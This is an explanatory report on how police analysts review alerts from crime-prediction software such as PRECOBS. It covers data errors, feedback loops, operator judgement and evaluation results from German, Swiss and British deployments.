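# Human checks on automated crime analysis: trained analysts, second reviewers and checklists

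## How does a crime prediction get from a police report to a patrol?

Predictive policing is the use of crime data and software to estimate where crime is likely to happen next, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that the police can act beforehand. PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) is one such program, which the German company IfmPt built mainly to forecast home burglaries. Swiss police have used it since 2013, according to *Precobs* (2023), an entry on the software by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that tracks automated decision-making. The program searches recent burglary reports for cases that look like the work of a professional, and issues alerts for small areas where it estimates a raised risk of burglary over the next few days. The analyst running the software, called the operator, accepts or rejects each alert before it can reach a patrol.

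Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, describe the model as fairly simple and its main contribution as automating work that crime analysts used to do by hand. Automation gives the police forecasts sooner; those made by hand tended to be out of date by the time they arrived. Egbert and Krasmann (2019), in a project report from Hamburg, likewise call predictive policing evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

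### Places and persons

PRECOBS makes forecasts about places. Its inputs are usually the time of a burglary, how the burglar got in, what was taken, the type of housing and the address with its map coordinates, none of which describes a suspect.

Other tools score people. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began using its Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", to identify the people at highest risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officers then approached those people and told them the police were watching them. A mistake in such a system affects a named person, whereas a mistake in a burglary alert sends a car to the wrong streets. Systems are usually sorted by whether they focus on people or places, though place-based alerts can also affect individuals, because officers in an alert area may stop cars and check passers-by. Wahl (2025), in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive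 Policing" Systems*, summarises research by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, which treats location-focused and person-focused systems separately.

### The fieldwork

Most of what outsiders know about the daily handling of burglary alerts comes from Egbert and Leese. Between 2016 and 2019 they studied 11 police departments, seven in Germany and four in Switzerland, that were using, testing or developing prediction software. They held 62 interviews, most of them with police officers, including crime analysts, shift supervisors and patrol officers, and the rest with people who designed the programs. They also watched analysts at work, attended a meeting of PRECOBS users in 2018, wrote 40 field protocols and collected 378 documents, such as manuals, internal guidelines and evaluations.

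This is good evidence of how people work and what worries them about it, but weaker evidence of how often these things happen. The researchers could not interview every level of staff in every department, they anonymised what they heard, and they warn that local differences make the findings hard to generalise. This kind of study also does not measure how many bad alerts the operators stopped or let through.

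### Near repeats and the first 72 hours

A near repeat is a burglary that happens soon after an earlier one and close to it. Criminologists have tested this pattern most extensively on home burglaries. The usual explanation is that a burglar acts like a forager. He scouts a neighbourhood, learns which houses are worth entering, uses that knowledge again nearby after a first success, and moves on before the police can respond.

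PRECOBS applies this idea in two steps. Before a department starts using the program, a simulation runs through the department's past burglaries and identifies the areas where near repeats have been most common. After that, a new burglary in one of these areas sets off an alert if it has features, called triggers, that suggest a professional. Examples are drilling quietly through a window and taking only jewellery, which is easy to carry and sell. Anti-triggers are features that suggest an amateur who will not be back, such as smashing a pane, which makes noise, or taking a television, which is awkward to carry.

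The program therefore forecasts repeats of crimes already on record and cannot predict the first burglary in a series. It also depends heavily on a few recorded details. The finding that burglaries cluster is based on large numbers of cases, but the claim that this particular burglar is a professional is inferred from how he opened a window and what he took.

The departments assumed that the likelihood of a follow-up burglary falls rapidly after 72 hours. Alerts usually stayed active for five to seven days, but a patrol that arrives on the fourth day has probably missed the period of highest risk. Part of that period has often passed before the police receive a report. For example, a family that returns from a week's holiday to find a forced door may be reporting a burglary too old to act on.

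### From the report to the alert

Suppose a burglar enters an empty flat at 5 p.m., and the tenant comes home at 7 p.m. and calls the police. The emergency call centre opens a file with the time of the call, the address and the caller's name, and sends a patrol. The officers fill in a reporting form, on paper or on a tablet, that covers when the burglary happened, how the burglar got in and what is missing. A supervisor should look over the form, and in some departments a quality manager at the station reads it again.

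The report then enters a database, and every department kept at least two. Investigators use a case file database, which holds better verified information but fills slowly. A second, administrative system, the process management database, tracks incidents and who is responsible for them, and its entries are quick and provisional. The departments fed the prediction software from this second system, although it wasn't designed for crime analysis, because the verified data would have come too late. Using the provisional entries increases the risk of errors in the record.

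By the next morning, colleagues have corrected some of these entries. At one station, the day shift began at seven and the corrections were usually complete by about half past nine. Across the departments, operators typically started the software between ten and eleven, and the results were ready to send about 15 to 30 minutes later. In the example, a notice could reach the local station by half past eleven, eighteen and a half hours after the burglary, leaving more than two of the three critical days.

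For most departments, running the program once a day was enough. Burglars who rely on darkness and empty homes strike at regular times, so after a burglary at dusk the police have about 20 hours before the same opportunity returns. One department ran the program twice a day. Another tried an extra evening run and found it added little.

### Where the process stops

After the software produces an alert, a human must approve it before anything else happens. The operator sees the area on a map together with the data behind the alert. PRECOBS marks missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta. The operator reviews the record, looks for background the software did not have, and decides whether to approve the alert. On a Monday morning in the summer of 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station confirmed all but one of the alerts from the weekend's burglaries. He rejected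 that one because the break-in looked like the result of relationship trouble, which made a series unlikely.

Engineers call this arrangement a human "in the loop", meaning that the automated process stops at a set point and continues only if a person approves. A human "on the loop" supervises a process that continues unless they step in. If the person is absent or distracted, a process with a human on the loop still sends out bad alerts, while one with a human in the loop holds back all alerts, including good ones.

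All the departments in the study chose to keep an operator in the loop. One officer told Egbert and Leese that full automation would have been no technical problem. Several interviewees distrusted the software's ability to make sense of unreliable crime records, and police forces also have to be able to justify the measures they take. Ajil and Staubli (2023) reach a compatible conclusion about the Swiss case in *Predictive policing and negotiations of (in)formality*: the software formalises how police think and operate, but the human agent remains central to its use.

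The operator can only approve or reject the alerts the software produces. If the software misses a crime series, there is no alert to review, although an experienced analyst may spot the pattern independently.

### From the memo to the street

For each accepted alert, the operator writes a memo, usually a single page sent by email. A map takes up much of the memo. PRECOBS draws a circle of 400 metres around the burglary, and the operator can replace it with a more sensible boundary, such as a main road or a railway line. Coloured tiles of 250 by 250 metres can show where burglars have been most active. Some departments left the tiles out after noticing that patrols went to the red ones and neglected the rest. The memo also lists, below the map, the address, the time and method of the burglary, the stolen goods and, in some departments, advice on whether to send officers in uniform or in plain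 clothes.

The memo goes to a planning unit and then to the local stations, which fit the alert into their shifts. One department labelled its alerts by time of day. A "sera" alert, for burglaries at dusk, required patrols only around dusk rather than all day for seven days. Patrol officers generally received a shorter handout with little more than the map and the dates.

An accepted alert does not guarantee a patrol. Most departments had no special units for this and relied on ordinary patrols to cover the area between other calls. An analyst said that on busy days the stations near the city centre had no time to do this.

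Patrol officers also receive less information than the operator had. A memo gives the facts of the original burglary but not how reliable they are or how confident the operator felt, and the handout leaves out most of what the memo contains. Officers therefore have little basis for a second check, and the operator is usually the last person to see the evidence behind an alert.

### Two ways to be wrong

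An operator can release a faulty alert, meaning one based on wrong or missing data, a software fault or a type of crime the model does not cover. Police then patrol streets with no special risk and may check residents without good reason. An operator can also suppress a sound alert, and the police then lose a chance to deter the next burglary. Being stricter makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. For example, an operator who rejected every alert with a missing value would release fewer faulty alerts, but would also reject sound ones whose paperwork was incomplete.

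It is hard to tell afterwards which mistake, if any, occurred. An alert gives a probability, so a sound alert can expire without a burglary. A quiet week may also mean that the patrols deterred burglars, and a burglary can follow a faulty alert by coincidence. Counting burglaries in the alert areas therefore does not show whether the operator judged well. To find out, someone has to review the record and decide whether the alert should have been released, given the information available at the time.

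Some valid alerts are dropped because there are too many to handle. One analyst had 20 alerts active at once, far more than the patrols could cover, and admitted to choosing among them more or less at random. Other operators tightened the software's criteria when there were too many alerts. This keeps the workload manageable, but nobody reviews the valid alerts that fall below the new threshold.

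### PRECOBS since the fieldwork

IfmPt brought out a second version, PRECOBS Enterprise, in 2019. By June 2023 AlgorithmWatch listed the developer as LogObject AG.

Three Swiss cantons have used PRECOBS: Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Landschaft. Basel-Landschaft stopped in 2020 because the program no longer met the increased requirements of its crime analysis. Solothurn decided against PRECOBS and uses other software, Picar, for tasks such as displaying crimes visually and comparing images. The 2023 entry lists no end date for Zurich or Aargau, but it is unclear whether they were still using the program.

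According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, the Aargau police complained in April 2020 that there were now too few burglaries for PRECOBS to use. Burglaries in Switzerland fell by 44 per cent on average between 2012–2014 and 2017–2019, and by less than that in Zurich and Aargau. AlgorithmWatch concludes that PRECOBS probably had little effect. The comparison is evidence against a large effect, but it cannot rule out a small one, because it uses totals for whole cantons and the program directs patrols to a few streets for a week. Burglaries rose again in 2022 and 2023.

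German states made different choices. The Bavarian state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) reported on a test in Munich and Mittelfranken that began in October 2014, after which the interior minister announced the permanent purchase of PRECOBS or a comparable program. Baden-Württemberg started a pilot in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 2015, after a steep rise in burglaries. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner, 2023) evaluated the pilot's second phase, which ran from 2017 to 2018. Egbert and Leese count six PRECOBS users among their 11 departments: Bavaria, Lower Saxony, the three Swiss cantons and the city of Zurich. Their list omits Baden-Württemberg, so the true number was probably seven. Other departments developed their own tools, such as SKALA and KrimPro. None of these accounts establishes whether any German state still uses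 PRECOBS.

In mid-December 2025, the Dutch police stopped using their own crime-prediction system, which they had used nationwide since 2017. NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS* reports that the force could not establish the system's operational value because it had never set clear goals or measurable criteria for success.

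## What goes wrong before an analyst sees the result?

By the time an operator opens an alert, several people have written and corrected the report behind it, and software has moved it between databases and placed it on a map. The data can go wrong in four ways. A record may be wrong or incomplete. A record may become accurate only after the police have acted on it. Software may mishandle data that officers entered correctly. Some crimes never enter the database, so it can give a misleading picture of crime even if every record in it is true.

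### Errors in a single record

The time of a burglary is often uncertain. Burglars choose empty homes, so residents usually know only when they left and when they came back, which can be anywhere from a few hours to more than a week apart. The file may then give the time only as "weekend". This is a serious weakness for near-repeat forecasting, which depends on how recently a burglary took place.

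The method of entry can be just as unclear. Marks on a window frame may fit either levering or drilling, or the burglar may have come in through an unlocked back door. Victims often notice days later that something else is missing. Two officers with the same training may describe the same scene differently.

Officers then have to fit what they saw into the categories of a form. An analyst quoted in *Criminal Futures* counted about 50 codes related to residential burglary, in a system designed for detailed crime statistics. An officer who cannot remember the exact code may enter the general one for grand larceny and give an apartment as the location. The analyst then has to read the officer's free-text notes to find out what happened. If a brother smashed a piggy bank and took the money, it was larceny, but if someone kicked in the door, it was burglary. The notes don't always make this clear,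 because officers use their own abbreviations and sometimes write ambiguously.

Officers also take shortcuts. One analyst said his colleagues knew the code for levering by heart and often entered it whatever the burglar had done. Tablets and laptops were supposed to improve reporting, but some of the programs were so awkward that officers picked the first item in a drop-down menu to save time.

A wrong entry of this kind can do more damage than a blank because the operator can easily see that a value is missing, but nothing about "levering" shows that it is wrong. Drilling is a trigger, so an officer who enters a drilled window as levered may remove the detail that would have set off an alert.

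Analysts were reluctant to blame their colleagues for incomplete reports. A patrol officer who returns to the station at 3:30 a.m., half an hour before his shift ends, may enter the essentials and leave the rest for the next day. He wants to close the case and gains nothing from the extra work that would give the analyst good data. One department with about 1,600 officers held an information event before it introduced PRECOBS, sent out a reporting manual and reminded everyone to complete reports within 24 hours. The researchers still found careless reporting across the departments. Their interviews show that analysts know these errors well, though not how often they occur.

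### Addresses that land in the wrong place

Before software can measure the distance between two burglaries, it has to turn each address into map coordinates, a step called geocoding. If it doesn't recognise an address, perhaps because of a spelling mistake or a new street, the burglary is left off the map. If it picks a street of the same name in another suburb, the burglary appears in the wrong place. Some programs fall back on an approximate point, such as the middle of the street.

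Small shifts in a burglary's mapped location matter when the forecast covers a small area. On a map with tiles of 250 by 250 metres, moving a burglary 130 metres east from the centre of its tile puts it in the next one. Moving a burglary across the boundary of one of PRECOBS's preselected areas can also create or prevent an alert.

The usual measure of geocoding quality is the match rate, the share of addresses for which the software finds coordinates. Even when the rate is high, many of the missing addresses can be in one area. Suppose a city records 1,000 burglaries and the software places 950 of them, a match rate of 95 per cent. If 30 of the 50 missing burglaries happened on a new estate that had 40 in all, the map shows only ten there. An address placed in the wrong suburb also counts as a match. A department therefore also needs to know where the unmatched addresses are and whether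 the matched ones are correct.

### Who checks the report

In one department, a central database unit checks the report again after the supervisor and the station's quality manager have done so. The crime analyst can then ask for a correction if an obvious error remains.

In practice, these checks depend on who has time. At one station, most burglary reports came in between 4 p.m. and 2 a.m., when few officers were on duty. The supervisor was supposed to check the reports but rarely did, so proper checking began with the day shift.

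The checks are also limited because only the reporting officer has seen the scene, and everyone after him works mainly from what he wrote. A second reader can notice that the time is missing, or that the code for theft doesn't fit a note about a kicked-in door. But if the officer records that a window was levered open when it was actually drilled, the reader has no reason to question it. Another reader of the same form would do little to catch this error, whereas a photograph of the window or a call to the officer might.

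### Late reports and late corrections

Some victims wait several days before they tell the police. If someone reports a burglary after five days, PRECOBS still treats it as new and issues an alert, even when the victim knows roughly when it happened. One analyst said this happened a lot and that he could do nothing with such alerts.

Corrections can also come late or not at all. Investigators often narrow down the time of a burglary, but according to another analyst, nobody then changed the entry from "weekend". Officers work in shifts, so further information may have to wait until the person responsible is back on duty. That information can change the type of crime. One senior officer said a burglary could be reclassified as property damage three days after the first report. By then, the days when an alert based on the first version was most valuable would have passed.

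The departments could have avoided many of these errors by waiting for the investigators' case files. But an analyst complained that when a case took two or three days to reach the system, the resulting alerts were practically over by the time they started. The departments therefore tried the provisional entries in the process management database and judged them good enough. One analyst described working with completely unvalidated entries half an hour after officers had made them, and hurrying to confirm as many as possible.

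Waiting overnight for corrected records does almost no harm, however, because a burglar who works at dusk is unlikely to return before the next dusk. Waiting another two days would use up most of the critical 72 hours, so the police could use the first round of corrections but had to do without the later ones. If the risk fell more slowly than the 72-hour assumption implies, the case files would be more useful for forecasting.

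### Faults in software and data processing

Software can also produce bad results from good records. One example comes from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a British project to build shared analytical tools for police forces. West Midlands Police is a founding partner. The project's Most Serious Violence model was meant to identify people who would commit their first offence with a gun or knife within two years.

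The project presented the model in November 2019 to the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner (PCC). The slides, published as West Midlands PCC's *NDAS An overview* (2019), gave a precision of 73 per cent. Precision is the share of the people a model flags who go on to do what it predicted. According to a later account, the team had believed that 54 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire, would commit such an offence.

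These figures were wrong. While preparing the model for use, the team examined how a new way of organising the data would affect it, and found a coding error in the definition of the training dataset, the past cases from which the model learns. The team admits the error in West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) but doesn't explain it further. Errors of this sort can inflate precision by giving the model information it would not have in real use, such as records made after the offence it is supposed to predict.

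After fixing the code, the team reported in West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) that the true precision was "significantly lower" than it had first appeared. It had already concluded in March that it could not predict a first gun or knife offence with any degree of precision from the available data. The coding error had therefore hidden the possibility that the task might be impossible with these records. One committee member suggested this in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), and the committee formally advised the team to examine whether police data lacked some of the relevant information.

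The team then tried the easier task of predicting any serious violence, not just a person's first offence with a gun or knife. In a preliminary test on historical data, it reconstructed which 65 people an existing police programme would have selected for help in avoiding knife crime. Of these, 24 committed serious violence within two years. The new model rated 29 of the 65 as being at elevated risk, and 13 of those 29 (45 per cent) committed serious violence, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31 per cent). The difference is modest and comes from one small group. By November 2021 the project had paused its work on serious violence, according to West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022).

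The people who built the model found the error before any force used it. A committee member credited them for this but warned that an inaccurate model could have led to sanctions against people without any reasonable basis. The committee had seen the 73 per cent figure four months earlier, but it could not have detected a coding mistake from a summary figure. An officer reviewing one flagged person would have had no better chance of noticing the mistake, since that person's police record could be accurate. The error also made the model look good, and people tend to search harder for mistakes when results are disappointing.

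Faults can also arise when software combines records. Between 2020 and 2022, Local Government Lawyer reported, West Midlands Police repeatedly merged the records of two people with the same name and date of birth. Both had been victims of crime and one was also a suspect. Officers trying to find a person about a serious safeguarding concern went to the wrong address, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, reprimanded the force. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) notes that analytical tools may assess people on data that are partly about someone else, that no permanent technical fix was available and that nobody could be sure how often the error had occurred.

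Records can disappear too. On 9 January 2021, British police accidentally deleted more than 150,000 fingerprint, DNA and arrest records from national systems. Computer Weekly's *Loss of 150,000 police records made worse by management failures* cites a Home Office review that traced the loss to a single coding error. If a forecasting program lost burglary reports this way, some alerts would never appear.

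A model can deteriorate even without a programming error if someone changes the data it uses. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess describe a model in Bristol that scored children's risk of sexual exploitation. It originally used records from the police, the city council and other agencies. The police then wanted to cover all five council areas in their region, but talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the police used only their own data. These data covered victims and perpetrators of crime but left out social information the model had used before, such as school absence.

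Council staff noticed that children they considered vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Reviewers from Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, wanted to test the models, but nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. The council had stopped using the models by June 2023.

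The Bristol staff could see that something was wrong because they knew many of the children from their work. A burglary analyst rarely has that advantage, because even an analyst who knows the neighbourhood well doesn't know which house a burglar will choose next.

### Crimes missing from the data

Police databases contain the crimes that people report and those that officers discover. Neither group is a fair sample of all crime. *Bad data worse predictions*, published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, points out that the police may underestimate crime where few victims report it and overestimate it where many do. Reporting and recording habits also change from year to year, so an apparent rise in crime may partly reflect those changes.

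Critics of predictive policing use the term "dirty data" for records shaped by biased or unlawful policing. If officers stop people in one district without good reason and ignore the same behaviour in another, the records may be accurate about what the officers found. But they will still give a false comparison between the two districts, and software that learns from them will repeat the error.

Forecasts can then preserve the error through a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but past records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The police send 60 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. If every patrol finds one offence, the new records again show 60 and 40. These records seem to confirm the forecast, but they reflect only where the police looked, so collecting more of them will never correct the error. If the police instead sent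 all 100 patrols to the district with the higher count, the other would soon seem to have no drug dealing.

The NDAS team avoided geographical data in its early models because of this problem. In its July 2020 submission, the team explained that such data can direct more police to places that already have many, where they gather more data and so attract still more police. Location can also stand in for ethnicity when people of one ethnic group are concentrated in an area. The team nevertheless planned to use geographical data in a new model of firearms crime, arguing that communities urgently needed protection and that decision-makers had to know where the crime was taking place. These are arguments for accepting the risk of a feedback loop, but they do not reduce that risk.

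Patrols distort burglary forecasts less than drug-crime forecasts, because officers discover most drug offences themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries. *Criminal Futures* describes the reporting rate for burglary as generally high because most victims are insured and need a police report to make a claim. Sending more patrols into a street therefore does little to increase the number of burglaries on record there. PRECOBS also issues an alert only after a new burglary, so patrols alone cannot keep an area under alert.

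That answers the feedback argument fairly well for this kind of software, but it doesn't address uneven reporting. People without insurance have less reason to call the police. If many of them live in the same neighbourhood, its burglaries will be underrepresented in the past data PRECOBS uses to select its alert areas. The software may then leave the neighbourhood out, in which case even a reported burglary there would not produce an alert. The harm here is a lack of protection, whereas critics of predictive policing more often worry about too much police attention.

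Patrols in an alert area can also affect other databases. Officers who go there to deter burglars may check passers-by and find drugs or stolen goods. PRECOBS doesn't use those records, but another program might, and its data would then include offences that police discovered only because of a burglary forecast.

### What a single alert can reveal

An operator can see that a value is missing and can often spot a contradiction within a record. The operator can also identify a late report by comparing the date of the burglary with the date the victim called. A plausible but wrong entry is much harder to detect, and so is an entry that someone will correct two days later, because both look normal on the morning of the analysis.

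An analyst can spot a software fault in an individual alert only when the result is odd, such as a burglary mapped to the middle of a lake. Someone must compare many forecasts with what happened afterwards, or examine the code, to find an error that affects every result slightly or makes a whole model seem more accurate than it is. Gaps in reporting don't show in an alert. To find them, the police need information from outside their own records, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

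## What can a trained analyst catch that the software cannot?

PRECOBS has no data on why someone broke in. An operator can ask, and the answer often settles whether another burglary nearby is likely.

### Facts outside the record

In an interview for *Criminal Futures*, one operator described an alert for a flat that the operator knows has been vacant for four weeks, where the intruder may only have wanted a place to sleep. If only a PlayStation was missing, he suspected a quarrel between partners or something to do with drugs. Another operator remembered burglaries in which someone had fetched a television after a break-up. The intruders in these cases are unlikely to return to burgle the house next door.

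A basement is technically part of the flat, so a thief who breaks into one and takes the bicycles can appear in the data as a home burglar. One team ruled out near repeats in such cases because bicycle thieves were not the professionals it wanted to deter. An alert can also be pointless even if every value on the screen is correct, because the police may have already arrested the burglar without anyone entering the arrest in the database.

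Some of this knowledge is more certain than the rest. An operator can confirm a vacancy or an arrest with a phone call, but can only guess that a quarrel explains a missing PlayStation, since a professional burglar who hears a key in the door may also leave with only one item. PRECOBS can also discount a burglary in which a television was stolen without any information about a break-up, because that kind of theft already counts as an anti-trigger.

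According to Gerstner's evaluation of the first phase of the Baden-Württemberg pilot, police officers relying on experience would reach much the same decisions as the program's trigger rules produce, but more slowly. An operator who reads the same fields and applies the same rules by eye therefore adds very little. The review is useful when the operator brings in another fact or recognises a case that the rules don't fit.

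The operators in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe told Gerstner that their area includes districts of villas where a burglary happens perhaps once a year and a screwdriver isn't enough to break in. The burglars there are often professionals, they said, but seldom commit a series in one neighbourhood. In these districts, the details that PRECOBS counts as triggers may therefore suggest that a series is unlikely.

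The colours on the PRECOBS screen help with part of the review. A yellow field, for example, shows where a call to the reporting officer might fill a gap. But the colours can only draw attention to the record, so they cannot show that the flat was vacant if nobody wrote that down.

### Two days of training

The departments in *Criminal Futures* disagreed about who was suited to supervise a program that searches for patterns. If the job were only pressing a button and comparing the result with the record, someone without police experience could do it for less money, but working out what happened in a burglary takes more than that.

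Most interviewees wanted operators to have some experience of crime analysis, skill with spreadsheets and statistics programs, and favourable appraisals. Departments using PRECOBS typically chose existing staff and sent them on a two-day course run by the vendor, IfmPt. Some also hired analysts straight from university. Most departments had between three and six people who could run the program.

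An analyst may be able to learn a fairly simple program in two days, but knowing which streets are full of villas or which colleagues enter "levering" for every burglary has to come from earlier police work. Research cited in the same book suggests that people lose skills when a machine takes over their tasks. The first operators could draw on years of doing analysis by hand, which their successors may never have done.

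Operators may also have too little time to use their skills. Those in Baden-Württemberg told Gerstner that they had no time for deeper analyses. Staff at both police headquarters found some of the program's near-repeat areas, which determine where alerts can arise, "odd" or "unclear". The operators still largely trusted the simulation that had selected these areas, though they were ready to question individual alerts.

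### When the operator is unsure

Under the official guidance, operators should reject an alert only if they know something that clearly contradicts it, such as an unrecorded arrest. A suspicion is not enough, so if an operator thinks it slightly more likely than not that a former partner broke in, the guidance still favours sending the patrols.

That may be a sensible rule if a missed burglary does much more harm than a wasted patrol. But every doubtful alert that an operator approves takes time from other police work. Police in Stuttgart spent an average of about 79 hours on each alert, and those in Karlsruhe about 31.

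Operators also had a personal reason to accept doubtful alerts. Senior officers assured them that they could trust their own judgement and needn't worry about a wrong decision. But *Criminal Futures* reports that several operators still thought it safer to accept an alert they doubted than to have to justify a wrong rejection afterwards. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, because these operators could see an alert's weakness and still approve it.

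Operators have reason to be cautious about rejecting alerts, because a wrong rejection is easier to recognize afterwards than a wrong acceptance. If an operator rejects an alert and a burglar strikes the same street two days later, the rejection is easy to blame. If the operator accepts a faulty alert and nothing happens, the patrols seem to have worked. The Baden-Württemberg interviews include this inference that the alerts must apparently be achieving something because there were hardly any follow-up burglaries. But recorded home burglaries in Germany had fallen from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017, in places with and without PRECOBS.

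Operators were also expected to give reasons for rejecting an alert, and many could offer only a "gut feeling". One said that operators sometimes had to overrule the machine on such a feeling, and that it was usually not far off. Another preferred to call it experience. He described a wealthy district of old houses that had no burglaries all summer and then two or three in a row. He would expect more within two to five days, whether or not the cases formally counted as near repeats.

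He described a type of district, a quiet period and a sudden cluster, so a department could write his intuition down as a rule and test it on past burglaries. Other intuitions may be just as sound, and *Criminal Futures* allows that they could be more accurate than the program when the data are poor. But nobody counted how often they were right, and a colleague has little to examine if the operator can't say what prompted the intuition. Some departments had operators discuss their verdicts with a colleague, and one gave them a checklist, partly to help them put their objections into words.

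Two operators differed on whether to send out an alert when a witness had seen the burglar. One would not send it, because the burglar has probably noticed the witness and won't risk being recognised in that neighbourhood. The other knew that a sighting was supposed to make a near repeat less likely, but kept the alert if there was already a known series in the municipality or nearby. He had no formal criteria for this and decided case by case.

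Both arguments are reasonable, and the first operator might agree with the second if he knew about a series. But whether a street got patrols could depend on who was at the desk that morning. A department could find out which view fits its own area better by counting how many past burglaries with a witness had a follow-up.

### More alerts than patrols

Even three new alerts a day add up to 21 live at any time if each lasts seven days. The analyst who faced 20 live alerts was therefore probably accepting just under three a day. The two Baden-Württemberg headquarters together accepted about 0.81 a day, which would give around six live alerts at a time.

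When there are far more alerts than patrols, the operator has to decide which of several sound alerts matters most, and background facts help less with that decision. Knowing that a flat was vacant is a good reason to drop one alert, but it doesn't help rank the other 19. The analyst said he had no criteria for the choice and might realise later that he should have chosen differently.

Some operators tightened the program's criteria, which is less arbitrary, and one also relaxed them when little was happening. *Criminal Futures* reports that only experienced, senior analysts dared to adjust the criteria, since they might have to answer for a burglary in an area they had filtered out. When analysts change the criteria, an alert no longer has a fixed meaning. The same burglary might set one off in a quiet June but not in a busy December, although the risk to the neighbours is the same.

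North Rhine-Westphalia's SKALA program calculates the probability of burglary for each area and labels the areas with the highest values as forecast areas. Under the state's procedure, the district police then assess these areas and choose among them before taking any action, according to Polizei NRW's *Evaluationsbericht SKALA Kurzfassung* (2018). Unlike the analyst with 20 alerts, they start with a ranking. They can also correct for crude boundaries. The first areas followed old voting districts of about 400 households, and some included woods or industrial land with no homes to burgle.

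### What the acceptance rates mean

Some departments told the researchers that they accepted about 50 per cent of their alerts, and others up to 80 per cent. We can't safely infer careful checking from the lower figure or good software from the higher one.

If 20 of 100 alerts are faulty, an operator who accepts the 80 sound ones and rejects the rest has an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. An operator who picks 80 at random has the same rate but will, on average, accept 16 faulty alerts and reject 16 sound ones. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the operator's judgement. It can fall because too few patrols are available, or rise because someone has tightened the settings and the weaker alerts no longer appear.

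Gerstner provides actual counts for the second phase of the Baden-Württemberg pilot, from August 2017 to June 2018.

| | Karlsruhe | Stuttgart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 81 | 227 | 308 |
| Accepted | 60 (74%) | 212 (93%) | 272 (88%) |
| Rejected | 20 (25%) | 15 (7%) | 35 (11%) |
| Kept under observation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(Elsewhere the evaluation gives 273 accepted alerts, with the extra one in Stuttgart.) The two headquarters used the same program in the same months, yet Karlsruhe rejected alerts almost four times as often. Its operators may have been stricter, or they may have received worse alerts.

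Another possible explanation lies in the types of alert, because operators in Baden-Württemberg helped to create many of the alerts they approved. Automatic alerts, which follow a burglary inside one of the near-repeat areas, made up only 23 per cent of those accepted. Two thirds were "operator forecasts", which followed a burglary close to such an area but outside it and depended on action by the operator. The remaining 10 per cent were "free" alerts, special cases that relied even more on the operator's view of local crime.

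Operator forecasts accounted for 71 per cent of accepted alerts in Stuttgart and 52 per cent in Karlsruhe. People are less likely to reject a forecast they helped make, which could explain part of Stuttgart's high rate. Testing this would require knowing how many alerts of each type the operators rejected, but the published totals combine all types.

The operators also seem to have accepted less precise burglary times when they saw a cluster forming. Half of the automatic alerts involved a burglary known to have happened within a window of four hours or less, while half of the operator forecasts involved a window of six hours or less. Gerstner suggests that some burglaries with long windows led to an alert because others had happened nearby.

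### What happened after the alerts

The second phase included an experiment that came closer to testing the alerts themselves. Between 29 October 2017 and 8 April 2018, operators reviewed alerts as usual. Each time they accepted one, they entered its number in a web application, which randomly assigned it to be sent out or held back. They sent out 95 and held back 76. For the alerts they held back, the local police responded to the original burglary as they normally would.

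These silent alerts give some idea of how much risk there was without special patrols. At least one further burglary followed 33 per cent of the silent automatic alerts (roughly six out of 18), but only 16 per cent of the silent operator forecasts (roughly nine out of 56). These numbers are small, and the comparison between the program and its operators isn't fair, because the automatic alerts already covered the areas with the strongest history of near repeats and the operator forecasts came from the fringes. The results do suggest that the operators widened the coverage by adding weaker alerts.

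Sending patrols had no clear effect in the simple comparison. Further burglaries followed 18 per cent of the automatic alerts that went out and 33 per cent of those that were withheld. With operator forecasts, burglaries were more common after those that went out (27 per cent) than after those that were withheld (16 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one.

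A statistical model that controlled for distance to main roads, distance to the near-repeat area and police presence gave a better result. Sending an alert was associated with 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries on average, or 0.53 fewer for automatic alerts alone. The average after a silent alert of any type was about 0.42. The estimate is hard to interpret because the model holds police presence constant, and alerts are supposed to prevent burglaries by increasing it.

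Gerstner considers it relatively certain that automatic alerts were more useful than the other types, and asks whether Stuttgart's many operator forecasts justified the heavy use of officers. Gerstner also raises the possibility that forecasts work more because some areas are prone to near repeats than because of how the burglar behaved. If so, an operator gains little by taking ten minutes to decide whether a window was drilled or levered, though an arrest or a vacant flat would still matter.

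The experiment did not test whether operators were right to reject alerts. Only accepted alerts were randomly assigned, so the rejected ones never entered the comparison. If operators were good at spotting bad alerts, fewer burglaries should have followed the alerts they rejected than the accepted alerts that were held back. There were just 35 rejections in 11 months, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

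In three cases, patrol officers asked why a burglary had not led to an alert, when the experiment had held it back. The operators took this as a sign that officers had begun to "think in triggers". Operators could also step in if they saw an unusual local cluster, regardless of the random choice, and did so five times.

### Forecasting and checking

Mohler and colleagues (2015) compared software and analysts more directly. In their trial, as Gerstner describes it, a computer and an analyst forecast crime for fixed squares on a map, and police used one of the two forecasts, chosen at random. Patrol officers could not tell which forecast their instructions came from. The approach is related to PredPol, an American program that uses a method borrowed from earthquake research. According to Gerstner, the method assumes that certain crimes lead to others much as earthquakes lead to aftershocks.

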